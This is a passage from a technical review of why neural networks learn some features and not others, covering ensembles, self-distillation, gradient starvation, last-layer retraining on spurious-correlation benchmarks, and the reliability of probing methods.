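| Eight averaged channels, the same for all | 68.85% | 72.90% |

A network given an eighth of the channels loses about 7 points of accuracy, but an ensemble of networks given different channels loses only 1.4 points. An ensemble whose members are all given the same averaged channels does much worse. The channels therefore contain overlapping evidence about the label, and networks given different channels can compensate for what the others miss.

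This supports the assumption that photographs contain redundant features. It is less direct evidence that a network given all the channels would ignore most of them, because the researchers chose which channels each network saw, whereas in the theory differences between networks must come from their starting weights. We also do not know whether separate channels correspond to separate parts of the object or to several versions of the same part.

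### Objections from repeated self-distillation

The theory also implies that if a student network combines its teacher's features with some of its own, a student of that student should learn still more. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, and repeating self-distillation for three rounds. With equal weight on the labels and the teacher's output, accuracy rose from 95.57% to 95.84% after the first round, then was 95.60% after the second and 95.59% after the third. A single round helped in almost every setting, but further rounds did not steadily improve accuracy.

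Allen-Zhu and Li had already mentioned in an appendix that repeating self-distillation adds very little. Their theory also implies that, with two features per class, the error from missing features should fall from 0.5μ to 0.25μ, then 0.125μ, so each round should gain half as much as the one before. After a first gain of 0.27 points, the next would be about 0.13, which is no larger than the variation between runs. The second round instead lost nearly all of the first gain, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. When the researchers altered the training images more heavily and gave more weight to the teacher, accuracy rose in every round, from 97.15% to 97.44%. The test is therefore inconclusive, partly because a network that is right on 95% of test images has few errors left to remove.

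Pham and colleagues also found that an ensemble always outperformed the student network distilled from it, even though the student improved as they increased the number of teachers from two to nine. They count this gap against the theory, under which the student should learn all the ensemble's features. The theorem does predict nearly equal accuracy, but it also gives us reason to expect the student to improve with more teachers.

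They suggest instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights increase the loss less. On CIFAR-10, the first round made the minimum flatter and later rounds had no consistent effect, and accuracy changed in much the same way. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the first round raised accuracy from 95.23% to 95.94%, but both measures of sharpness also increased. Flatness is a property of the weights, so a student could reach a flatter minimum and also learn more features.

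A more recent result challenges the idea that students learn more features. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) counted the internal features that became active for each image. Networks trained on labels alone used about 71, their distilled counterparts about 60, and the teacher about 59. This suggests that distillation can help a network make better use of fewer features. It is not a full test of Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, because the student imitated one teacher that itself used few features, and an internal feature need not correspond to a part of the object. Such counts can also depend on the method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measured how often the features found by sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into features, reappeared after retraining with another seed. Some reappeared almost every time and others almost never, so two lists of features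 can differ even for the same network.

### Do separately trained networks learn different features?

Recent studies agree that networks trained from different seeds end up with different weights, but this is weak evidence that they learned different features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the most important directions in a network's weight matrices depend on its initialization. Two networks could differ in this way just because they have similar hidden units in a different order. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) describes two networks that made the same predictions before and after training but divided the learned feature differently among their neurons.

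Predictions are more informative. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), four small networks trained separately on handwritten digits disagreed substantially on both ordinary test images and unusual ones. The networks had therefore learned different functions, but the differences could come from memorized details as well as from features.

In other cases the seed hardly matters. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a pretrained network, to predict brain activity. Adapters from 15 seeds had almost perpendicular weights, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.93, and averaging them gave almost no benefit. Changing the pretrained network did help. Perhaps pretraining had already determined which features were easy to use, so the seed had little influence. *Embryology of a Language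 Model* (2025) also found that small language models from four seeds shared most of their large-scale structure, although these were not fine-tuned from a common network.

The best recent evidence that separate networks hold different information comes from Yunis, who confirmed an earlier finding by Zhang and Bottou. Probes on new kinds of data did much better with the combined activations of several separately trained networks than with those of one larger network. However, *Entropy-regularized Gradient Estimators for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2025) cites work showing that a larger single model can provide the main benefits of an ensemble.

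In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a single ResNet-28-10 reached 81.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly better than the 81.13% reached by an ensemble of ten networks one-fifth as wide. But an ensemble of ten of the wide networks reached 84.69%. Greater width can therefore provide some of the benefit of averaging without removing the differences between seeds.

None of these studies gave networks two known, equally available features and recorded which one the network used for each seed. The evidence that the seed determines which feature a network uses is therefore still mostly indirect.

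### The case against the neural tangent kernel

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the NTK regime cannot produce the effects they describe. Features in this regime are fixed at initialization, so an ensemble can do better than a single model simply by having more features to combine. If that explains the ensemble's advantage, training the sum of the models directly should work at least as well, since the same features are available and training can find the best combination. Distillation should fail, because a single model lacks the other models' features and can't learn them.

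They tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 with linear models that used the fixed features of randomly initialized networks. In one version based on a small ResNet, the best single model reached 69.15% accuracy, an ensemble of ten reached 73.29%, and ten models trained together as one sum reached 74.71%. Distillation from the ensemble gave only 68.82%. Ordinary ResNet-34 networks improved with distillation but not when trained as a sum. A single network reached 93.65%, an ensemble 94.97%, the sum 93.12%, and a distilled network 94.59%.

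The reversal is strong evidence that ensembles of ordinary networks work differently, although the fixed-feature models were far less accurate, which makes them an imperfect comparison. The reversal also limits what the NTK accounts of starvation and availability can explain. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same for every seed, so these accounts can describe how a fixed set of features competes, but not how a network learns to detect wheels from one seed and headlights from another.

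### How unequal can the features be?

Chance and availability can both affect which feature a network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li allow one feature to be consistently stronger than the other, and prove that the network still has some chance of learning the weaker one instead. Their formula shows how quickly that chance shrinks as the difference in strength grows.

By the growth equation above, an overlap takes about 1/(2S·a₀²) to become large. The weaker feature therefore wins if its largest starting overlap is more than √(S₁/S₂) times the stronger feature's, where S₁ belongs to the stronger feature. Since S depends on the fourth power of strength, a feature that is c times weaker needs a starting overlap more than c² times as large to win. The starting overlaps are the largest of m random draws from a bell curve, so we can calculate how often the weaker feature wins. The results below are for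 100 hidden units per class and ignore near-ties.

| Advantage of the stronger feature | How often the weaker feature wins |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 0.03% |

With more hidden units, the largest overlaps become more alike and chance matters less. With 10,000 units, a feature with a 10% disadvantage wins only about 4% of the time. Frequency also matters, but less than strength. Because S is an average over examples, doubling a feature's frequency has about the same effect as making it 19% stronger.

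These figures depend on the fourth-power activation, so they are not estimates for practical networks. But they suggest that the seed matters only when features are nearly equal, as different parts of a car might be. Colour and shape in Jarvers and Neumann's images were probably much less equal, which would explain why their networks consistently relied on colour.

This also limits what ensembles can recover, because an ensemble can make up for random differences between networks but not for a preference they all share. If each network has a 6% chance of learning the weaker feature, an ensemble of ten has only a 46% chance of containing at least one network that learned it, and the other nine would dilute that network's contribution. At 0.03%, the ensemble would almost certainly miss the feature.

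## The view that the features are learned and the last layer ignores them

A network could also learn every feature in its earlier layers but give some of them too little weight in the last one. Fixing this would take little compute, because the last layer is only a linear classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, made the strongest case for this view by replacing only the last layer of trained networks.

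### Retraining the last layer

On Waterbirds, the method works as follows.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and the two groups of exceptions contain only 184 and 56 of the 4,795 pictures.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Take a small second set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, and record the 2,048 activations that the frozen network computes for each.
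4. Train a new last layer on these activations by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Kirichenko and colleagues do this ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

The background does not predict the label in the second set, so relying on it would not help the new layer classify. The new layer only computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so it cannot learn to detect birds by itself. If it classifies birds well, the information must already have been in those activations.

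The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and cue the network classifies worst. Retraining the last layer raised it from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a person is blond and few of the blond people are men, it rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, but it requires a group label for every training picture.

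Average accuracy on data like the training set fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. If both features were genuine, this drop would be a real loss, because the retraining makes the network rely less on one of them.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the networks, without retraining them, on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual mixture had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained with all the exceptions removed scored 38.4% and 94.0%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the other two could recognize birds almost as well as one trained without a competing cue. The result was similar when the task was to classify the background and the bird was the misleading cue. The logit for a picture was also close to the sum of the logits for its bird alone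 and its background alone, as expected if the network computes the two features separately and adds them at the end.

If the fault is in the last layer, methods that train the whole network to be more robust should not produce better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this on six image and text datasets in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer of each model changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. After this step, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points on any dataset, so group DRO had mostly improved the last layer.

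Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found something similar for networks tested on a new kind of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs. They trained ResNet-50 on several kinds, froze it, and then trained only the last layer on examples that included the new kind. They call this "cheating", because such examples are normally unavailable. This method beat the best existing ones by 10 to 15 points and usually came close to a network trained on all the kinds from the start, though it fell about 5 points short on a few. Pretrained networks without the ordinary training on the task did worse, so having many activations to choose from does not fully explain the result. But they did not isolate two competing features, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about suppression.

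This view has since become widely accepted. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art and treats ordinary training as enough to learn the features needed for every group.

### How much comes from pretraining

The networks in the main Waterbirds and CelebA experiments started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried other starting points, with very different results on the two datasets.

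| How the frozen layers were trained | Waterbirds, before and after retraining | CelebA, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |
| ImageNet, then the dataset without its rarest groups | 31.9% → 89.9% | 21.7% → 89.0% |
| The dataset only, from random weights | 6.9% → 53.9% | 39.8% → 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% after | 73.1% after |

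On Waterbirds, a network that had never been trained on the dataset reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with a new last layer. Training on Waterbirds added about four points, or about one when the training set had no exceptions. Izmailov and colleagues found an even smaller effect with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same birds. It scored 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of feature learning.

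The Waterbirds result therefore shows mainly that fine-tuning does not erase a feature the network already had. This matters in practice, but it does not show that a network will learn a new feature while an easier one already predicts the label. When the network started from random weights, the retrained last layer reached only 53.9%, barely better than guessing. That isn't clear evidence of suppression, because 4,795 pictures may be too few to learn to recognize birds. To distinguish suppression from a lack of data, we would need to know how well the same network does when trained from random weights on the birds alone.

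On CelebA, retraining worked well even without pretraining, so the network must have learned about hair colour from the dataset. But hair colour and gender are far from redundant there. Non-blond women make up 44% of the pictures, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14% and blond men 1%. Since most of the women are not blond, a classifier given only gender could do no better than always answering "not blond", which is right 85% of the time. The trained network was right 95% of the time, so it was clearly using hair colour, and retraining only corrected how much it also relied on gender. Removing the blond men would not make the two features redundant, because about three quarters of the women are not blond.

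CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, comes closer to full redundancy. Kirichenko and colleagues made a version that kept only toxic comments that mentioned an identity, such as a race or religion, and non-toxic comments that did not. BERT trained on this version had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 66.5%, compared with 70.1% when comments that broke this pattern were included. So a feature can remain usable even when another predicts every label, at least in a network that starts from pretrained weights.

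### What a single training run leaves out

If a network had learned all the useful features, a new linear classifier could use them, and adding a second network's activations would help little. Zhang and Bottou (2022) tested this in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times with different random seeds. They concatenated the networks' second-to-last-layer activations and trained a linear classifier on them for a new task, such as identifying species in the iNaturalist nature photographs.

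| Source of the activations | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One network four times as wide | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

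Joining ten networks added less than three points on ImageNet but almost twelve on iNaturalist. The extra activations can't explain this, because the wide network has the same number as four ResNet-50s combined but gained less than one point on iNaturalist. So each run must have learned something the others lacked, even though the runs were almost interchangeable on the task they were trained for.

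When Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50s together as one network, the network relied almost entirely on one of them. The ImageNet accuracies of the parts differed by as much as 73 percentage points. We would expect this from gradient starvation when the parts share an error signal.

Zhang and Bottou also saw signs that training discards features it has already learned. In tests where a classifier had to learn new classes from one or five examples each, they joined five snapshots from a single training run with a large step size. Together, the snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single snapshot. Weight decay seems to contribute to this loss of features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay had higher accuracy on that task than one trained without it (94.9% against 91.4%), but its activations were much less useful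 for CIFAR-100 (29.2% against 49.7%). For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, weight decay lowered accuracy by only three points. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that features trained without weight decay were about as good as any others, or better, on most of their datasets.

These transfer tests show that one run's features are incomplete, but not that a competing feature was the cause. Telling apart two species of beetle may require details that never helped to predict an ImageNet label, and training does not reward learning those details, with or without competition.

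*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) reports a more relevant test, on the same task. It uses Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which the network must detect tumours at a hospital whose images it has not seen. The method first trains one network and divides the examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. It then trains a second network to do well on whichever group that second network is doing worse on, which prevents it from succeeding with the first one's features alone. Finally, it trains a single network with two linear outputs, one to reproduce each network's answers.

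With these features frozen and a new last layer, accuracy at the new hospital was between 77.8% and 79.5%, depending on how the researchers trained that layer and chose its settings. With frozen features from ordinary training, it was between 69.2% and 70.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against Rosenfeld and colleagues, but they trained the last layer only on images from the original hospitals, while Rosenfeld and colleagues also gave theirs examples of the new kind. The ordinary features might have been enough if the last layer had also been trained on images from the new hospital. Results with the ordinary features also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Adding a third network to the procedure reduced accuracy to between 72.7% and 75.5%.

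Another of their experiments supports the view that a rich set of features is not enough if the last layer relies on the wrong one. In a set of coloured digits, colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did, but its relation to the label reversed in the test data. Using the same frozen features, a last layer trained in the ordinary way scored 35.6%, while last layers trained with six methods designed to avoid unstable cues scored 68% to 70%. A network given no colour information reached 72.1%.

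Other results suggest that some of the neglect happens earlier in the network. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures had been replaced. On images whose shape and texture indicated different classes, the share of shape-based answers rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A whole network trained on the same altered pictures reached 81.4%, so the new last layer accounts for only about a fifth of the difference. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that last-layer retraining works better if the network was first trained with spectral decoupling, the penalty on logits from the two-moons experiment. It also reports that retraining the step that combines activations from different parts of the picture works better than retraining the last layer alone.

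### Examples on which the features disagree

Last-layer retraining depends on examples that separate the two features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain earlier reports that it helps even when the retraining set is as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the size of the rare groups in both sets from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the retraining set was less balanced.

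The original last layer therefore weighted the features roughly as its training data justified, and only different data gave a reason to change the weights. So retraining the last layer on more side views of cars would probably not help a network that detects both wheels and headlights but relies on the wheels. Hill and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on data with a given balance worked about as well as training the whole network on data with that balance, which suggests that the imbalance had done little harm to the earlier layers. But their networks all started from pretrained weights, and in these experiments every training set contained exceptions.

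Exceptions also affect what the earlier layers learn. Suppose a network relies only on a background that is right 95% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it gives the answer suggested by the background a probability of 95%. The probability of the wrong answer, q, is then 0.05 on ordinary pictures and 0.95 on exceptions, and the average signal for learning the bird is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095.

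Half of this average signal comes from the exceptions, although they are only a twentieth of the pictures. If the background always predicts the label correctly, the network can keep becoming more confident. At 99.99% confidence, the average signal is 0.0001, about 950 times smaller than with the exceptions.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this range with coloured digits in five classes and a small convolutional network that started from random weights.

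| Training pictures in which colour matched the class | Worst-group accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained on digits with unrelated colours reached 94.5%. With 5% exceptions, then, almost all the information about the digit was available to a new last layer, even though the original last layer often did not use it. With no exceptions, much of the information was still available, but some had been lost or never learned. It is unclear how much of the 77.3% came from training, since untrained convolutional networks also preserve much of the information in an image.

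Another of their experiments controlled for this. They joined a simple picture of a 0 or a 1 to a harder one below it, much as Shah and colleagues had done, and trained ResNet-20 from random weights. With 1% or 5% exceptions, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. With no exceptions, they compared the result with a network trained only on the 0s and 1s, which had no reason to learn about the harder picture. The network trained on both pictures did better when the harder picture was another digit (99% against 92.5%). There was little difference when it was a piece of clothing or a vehicle, and for vehicles the control reached only 61.4%. So in two of the three cases, training with the harder picture, which also predicted the label perfectly, taught the network little that a new last layer could use.

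A more recent experiment also found that the features networks use depend on how often a shortcut matches the label. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 78.2% when an added shortcut matched the label in half of the training images. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the shortcut matched in 95% of them, and to 10.2%, about what guessing would give with ten classes, when it matched in all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether a probe could still have recovered the real features.

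Pretraining affects how well a network can detect a feature that receives no signal in later training. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer convolutional network quickly learns the spurious feature while its response to the other feature barely moves from its starting value. If the weights start out random, that value is close to zero. If pretraining has already taught the network to detect birds, it keeps a good bird detector, and the last layer is the main thing to fix. This may be why Hermann and Lampinen, who trained networks on fully redundant features without pretraining, found one feature suppressed, while Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the neglected feature.

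Genuine features rarely appear together in every photograph. A network that has learned only the wheels should be undecided about a car whose wheels are hidden, with q near 0.5, so that picture provides about half the signal of one that a network confidently gets wrong. Results from benchmarks with a few per cent of exceptions are therefore a fair guide to genuine features that sometimes appear apart, but a poor guide to features that always appear together.

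### An experiment that could settle the question

The existing studies differ in their images, architectures and amounts of data as well as in pretraining and exceptions. A direct test would vary only pretraining and exceptions. It could use pictures of objects with two parts, each sufficient to identify the object, and hide the easier part in 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 5% of the training pictures. Each network would start from random weights, from pretraining on pictures that include both parts, or from pretraining on pictures that lack the harder part.

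After training, the experimenters would fit a new last layer on pictures in which only one part is informative. *Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2020) uses similar test sets, in which only one of the training cues still predicts the label. The experimenters would need to compare the trained network with the same network before it was trained on the task, and with one trained on the harder part alone. Repeating each condition with many seeds would show whether different networks learned different parts, which might not be visible in an average.

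If the last layer is the main problem, the harder part should be almost as decodable as in the network trained on that part alone, even when training starts from random weights and includes no exceptions. If starvation is the main problem, the harder part should be little more decodable under those conditions than it was before training, and should become more decodable as exceptions become more common. In that case, pretraining on both parts should protect the harder part even without exceptions, and pretraining on pictures that lack the harder part should help much less.

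## How well probes recover the suppressed features

To tell gradient starvation from a fault in the last layer, researchers need to know how much of a neglected feature survives in the frozen network. They usually measure this by training a probe, but its accuracy is easy to misread. A probe for shape may score well by relying on colour, or by learning to compute shape from activations that preserve most of the image.

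### Probes that read the wrong feature

Colour can mislead a probe trained to detect shape even if the two match in only some of its training pictures. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can rely partly on a correlated feature even when the intended feature is enough to classify every training example correctly. Many probes may then fit the training data perfectly, and long training favours the one whose boundary is furthest from the nearest examples.

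Suppose a network's activations contain one number for shape and one for colour. The shape number is 3 or −3 in clear pictures and 1 or −1 in faint ones, and the colour number is always 1 or −1. Colour matches shape in the faint pictures but is unrelated to it in the clear ones. A probe that uses only the shape number classifies every picture correctly, and the nearest pictures are a distance of 1 from its boundary. A probe that adds the two numbers also classifies every picture correctly. Its nearest pictures are the faint ones, at a distance of (1 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41, and the clear ones whose colour doesn't match, at (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore leads to the second probe, because its nearest pictures are farther from the boundary. On a new faint picture whose colour doesn't match its shape, the two numbers add to zero, so this probe can't classify it.

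This also weakens a common test of whether a network uses a feature, in which researchers remove the direction a probe has found and check whether the network's accuracy falls. If a probe for shape relied partly on colour, removing its direction also removes some of the colour information. As Kumar and colleagues point out, accuracy can then fall even if the network never used shape.

The problem is common in ordinary photographs. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to recognize pictures that the first had wrongly classified as containing the object. Although its training pictures never included the object, the second probe could tell pictures with the object from those without it 74% of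 the time, compared with 81% for the standard probes. A probe for wheels could similarly score well by recognizing roads or windows.

The best safeguard is to test probes on pictures in which the features vary independently, as Hermann and Lampinen did. If such pictures are scarce, researchers can at least measure how much the correlated feature contributes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would still lead to success when transplanted. Transplants of early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful cue. On average, the real probes'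 AUROC was higher than the controls' by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

To test whether a shape probe relies only on colour, one can shuffle the shape labels among pictures of the same colour. If the probe does better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones, the advantage must come from something other than colour. But if shape and colour always match, all pictures of one colour have the same shape label, so shuffling changes nothing. Separating the two features then requires pictures in which they do not match.

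### What an untrained network already preserves

Even when a probe decodes the right feature, training may not have produced it. Hermann and Lampinen's probes decoded colour perfectly from an untrained network, because random weights preserve enough of the input to make this possible. Above-chance accuracy is therefore a poor threshold for concluding that a network has learned a feature.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, and a copy that kept the trained word embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word) but had random layers in place of all the later ones. Probes for a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, reached 91.3% accuracy on the embeddings alone, 95.7% after a random layer and 97.8% after a trained one, so the random layer supplied about two thirds of the improvement. When the task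 was to label phrases, the figures were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, so most of the improvement came from training. This difference could not have been found from the trained network's accuracy alone.

A suppressed feature therefore needs the untrained network as a baseline, as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

### Probes that do the work themselves

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost anything that can be computed from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave each distinct word a random tag from the 45 used in the part-of-speech task, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing the tag for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

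| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the largest can also memorize most of the random tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which researchers often used to keep probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

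A control task for the shape probe on the Trifeature images could use a random class for each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour. The probe would be trained to predict these classes and tested on other pictures of the same combinations. If it did almost as well on them as on shape, its shape score would be weak evidence that the network encodes shape.

Control tasks detect memorization, but not a probe that calculates a simple feature from its parts. If a nonlinear probe can read two binary digits, it can also learn their XOR, even if the network never computed it. A control task with random labels would not expose this, because two digits have only four combinations. Running the same probe on several networks is more informative. Hermann and Lampinen's nonlinear probes read the XOR less well when the easy feature was more predictive. The probes were of the same kind throughout,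 so the decline must reflect a change in the networks.

A high score on a control task does not always mean that the probe learned the task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the network contributes nothing to the control task. The random tags depend on which word appears, so a network that clearly represents word identity makes them easier to learn.

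Voita and Titov instead use description length to measure how much effort a probe needs. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. Lovering and colleagues later applied description length to whole networks.

1. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels at the full cost of log₂K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels.
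2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next, larger batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label, and add up the bits.

Suppose two probes each predict 1,000 binary labels in sequence. The first gives each value a probability of 50% for the first 10 labels, then gives the correct value a probability of 99%. The second reaches the same confidence only after 500 labels. Encoding the labels takes about 24 bits with the first probe and about 507 with the second, although their final accuracy is the same.

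On ELMo's word embeddings, a probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random tags had a description length of 302,000 bits, against 173,000 for the real ones. Description length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten probe designs, while accuracy ranked them wrongly in eight. Voita and Titov also counted bits with a second method, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. The two methods mostly agreed. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the second method ranked ELMo's trained second layer slightly below a random one.

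Description length could reveal a loss in a suppressed feature that doesn't show up in probe accuracy. A probe might decode shape with 95% accuracy whether or not colour was present in the model's training data, but need ten times as many examples to do so when colour was present. A short description length would still not show that the probe was reading shape, because it could be just as short for a probe that reads colour if the two features match in the probe's data.

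### Features that a network learns but represents weakly

A feature can also be fully decodable and still account for little of a network's activity. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann studied this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained networks with a separate output for each feature, so learning one feature did not remove the training signal for the others.

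To measure how strongly a network represented a feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict each activation from the feature's value, then calculated the share of the variance explained. A feature with two equally common values explains a variance of (d/2)², where d is the distance between the average activations for the two values. If one such feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its average activations are about 3.2 times as far apart.

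In the first experiment, the inputs were strings of binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The main runs repeated the easy digit four times so that both features involved four inputs, but a single copy gave similar results. The network was the one mentioned earlier, with four hidden layers. It output both features perfectly, although the easy one explained about ten times as much variance in its second-to-last layer.

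The easy feature was at least 98% decodable before training, and the network learned to output it almost at once, but the variance it explained kept growing long afterwards, most noticeably while the network was learning the hard feature. The units that ended up carrying the most information about the hard feature had initially carried the most about the easy one, and their response to the easy one also grew. In networks with four outputs, adding easy features reduced the variance that the other features explained, while adding hard features tended to increase the variance that the easier ones explained. The gap in explained variance between easy and hard features was also larger in deeper networks and with smaller starting weights.

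Learning order accounts for part of the gap. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest arises because a network can compute a complex feature in many ways. For example, it could compute the XOR of two digits as "at least one is on, but not both", or as "only the first is on, or only the second is". These methods produce different intermediate results, and the variance explained by the final answer does not fully account for them. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all combinations of the four digits. By this measure, the gap disappeared, but only in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

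How often a feature occurs also affects how much of the variance in activations it explains. The researchers trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in half of the inputs and the other in a tenth. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rare ones explained less variance. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself. A feature present in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one present in a tenth has 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Even if both moved the activations equally far, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

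How easily a network learns a feature does not reliably predict how strongly the network will represent it. In one experiment, networks classified the colour, texture and shape of a single object. Convolutional networks without residual connections, which let activations skip layers, represented colour most strongly. ResNet-18, which has these connections, represented shape most strongly, even though it learned colour first and shape last. In another experiment, the pictures contained three objects and each feature had only two classes, and ResNet-18 represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Follow-up tests showed that using two classes reduced shape's advantage and that adding the other objects reversed it.

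Dropout produced another exception. Without it, the easy digit dominated under every optimizer tested. With a moderate amount of dropout, networks trained with Adam and several other optimizers represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, but only at the very end of training. The easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard feature was 90–95%. With plain gradient descent, and in transformers trained on letter sequences, the easier features kept their advantage even with dropout.

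The researchers also checked whether the network used these directions. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference from the activations for every test input. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature on every input, and only extremely large shifts also changed its answer about the easy feature. The easy feature's direction worked in the same way but required a larger shift. The hard feature's direction, though weakly represented, was therefore enough to control the network's answer about that feature, but the network may also represent the feature in some other way.

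### What weak representation hides from other methods

Many tools for studying networks treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the directions in which activations vary most. In the digit experiment, the first two components showed only the easy feature. When the researchers discarded all but the top few components, the network's accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Each additional easy feature moved the hard one down the ranking by another component. In a network that has learned thousands of features, a plot of the top components could easily miss a complex feature that the network depends on.

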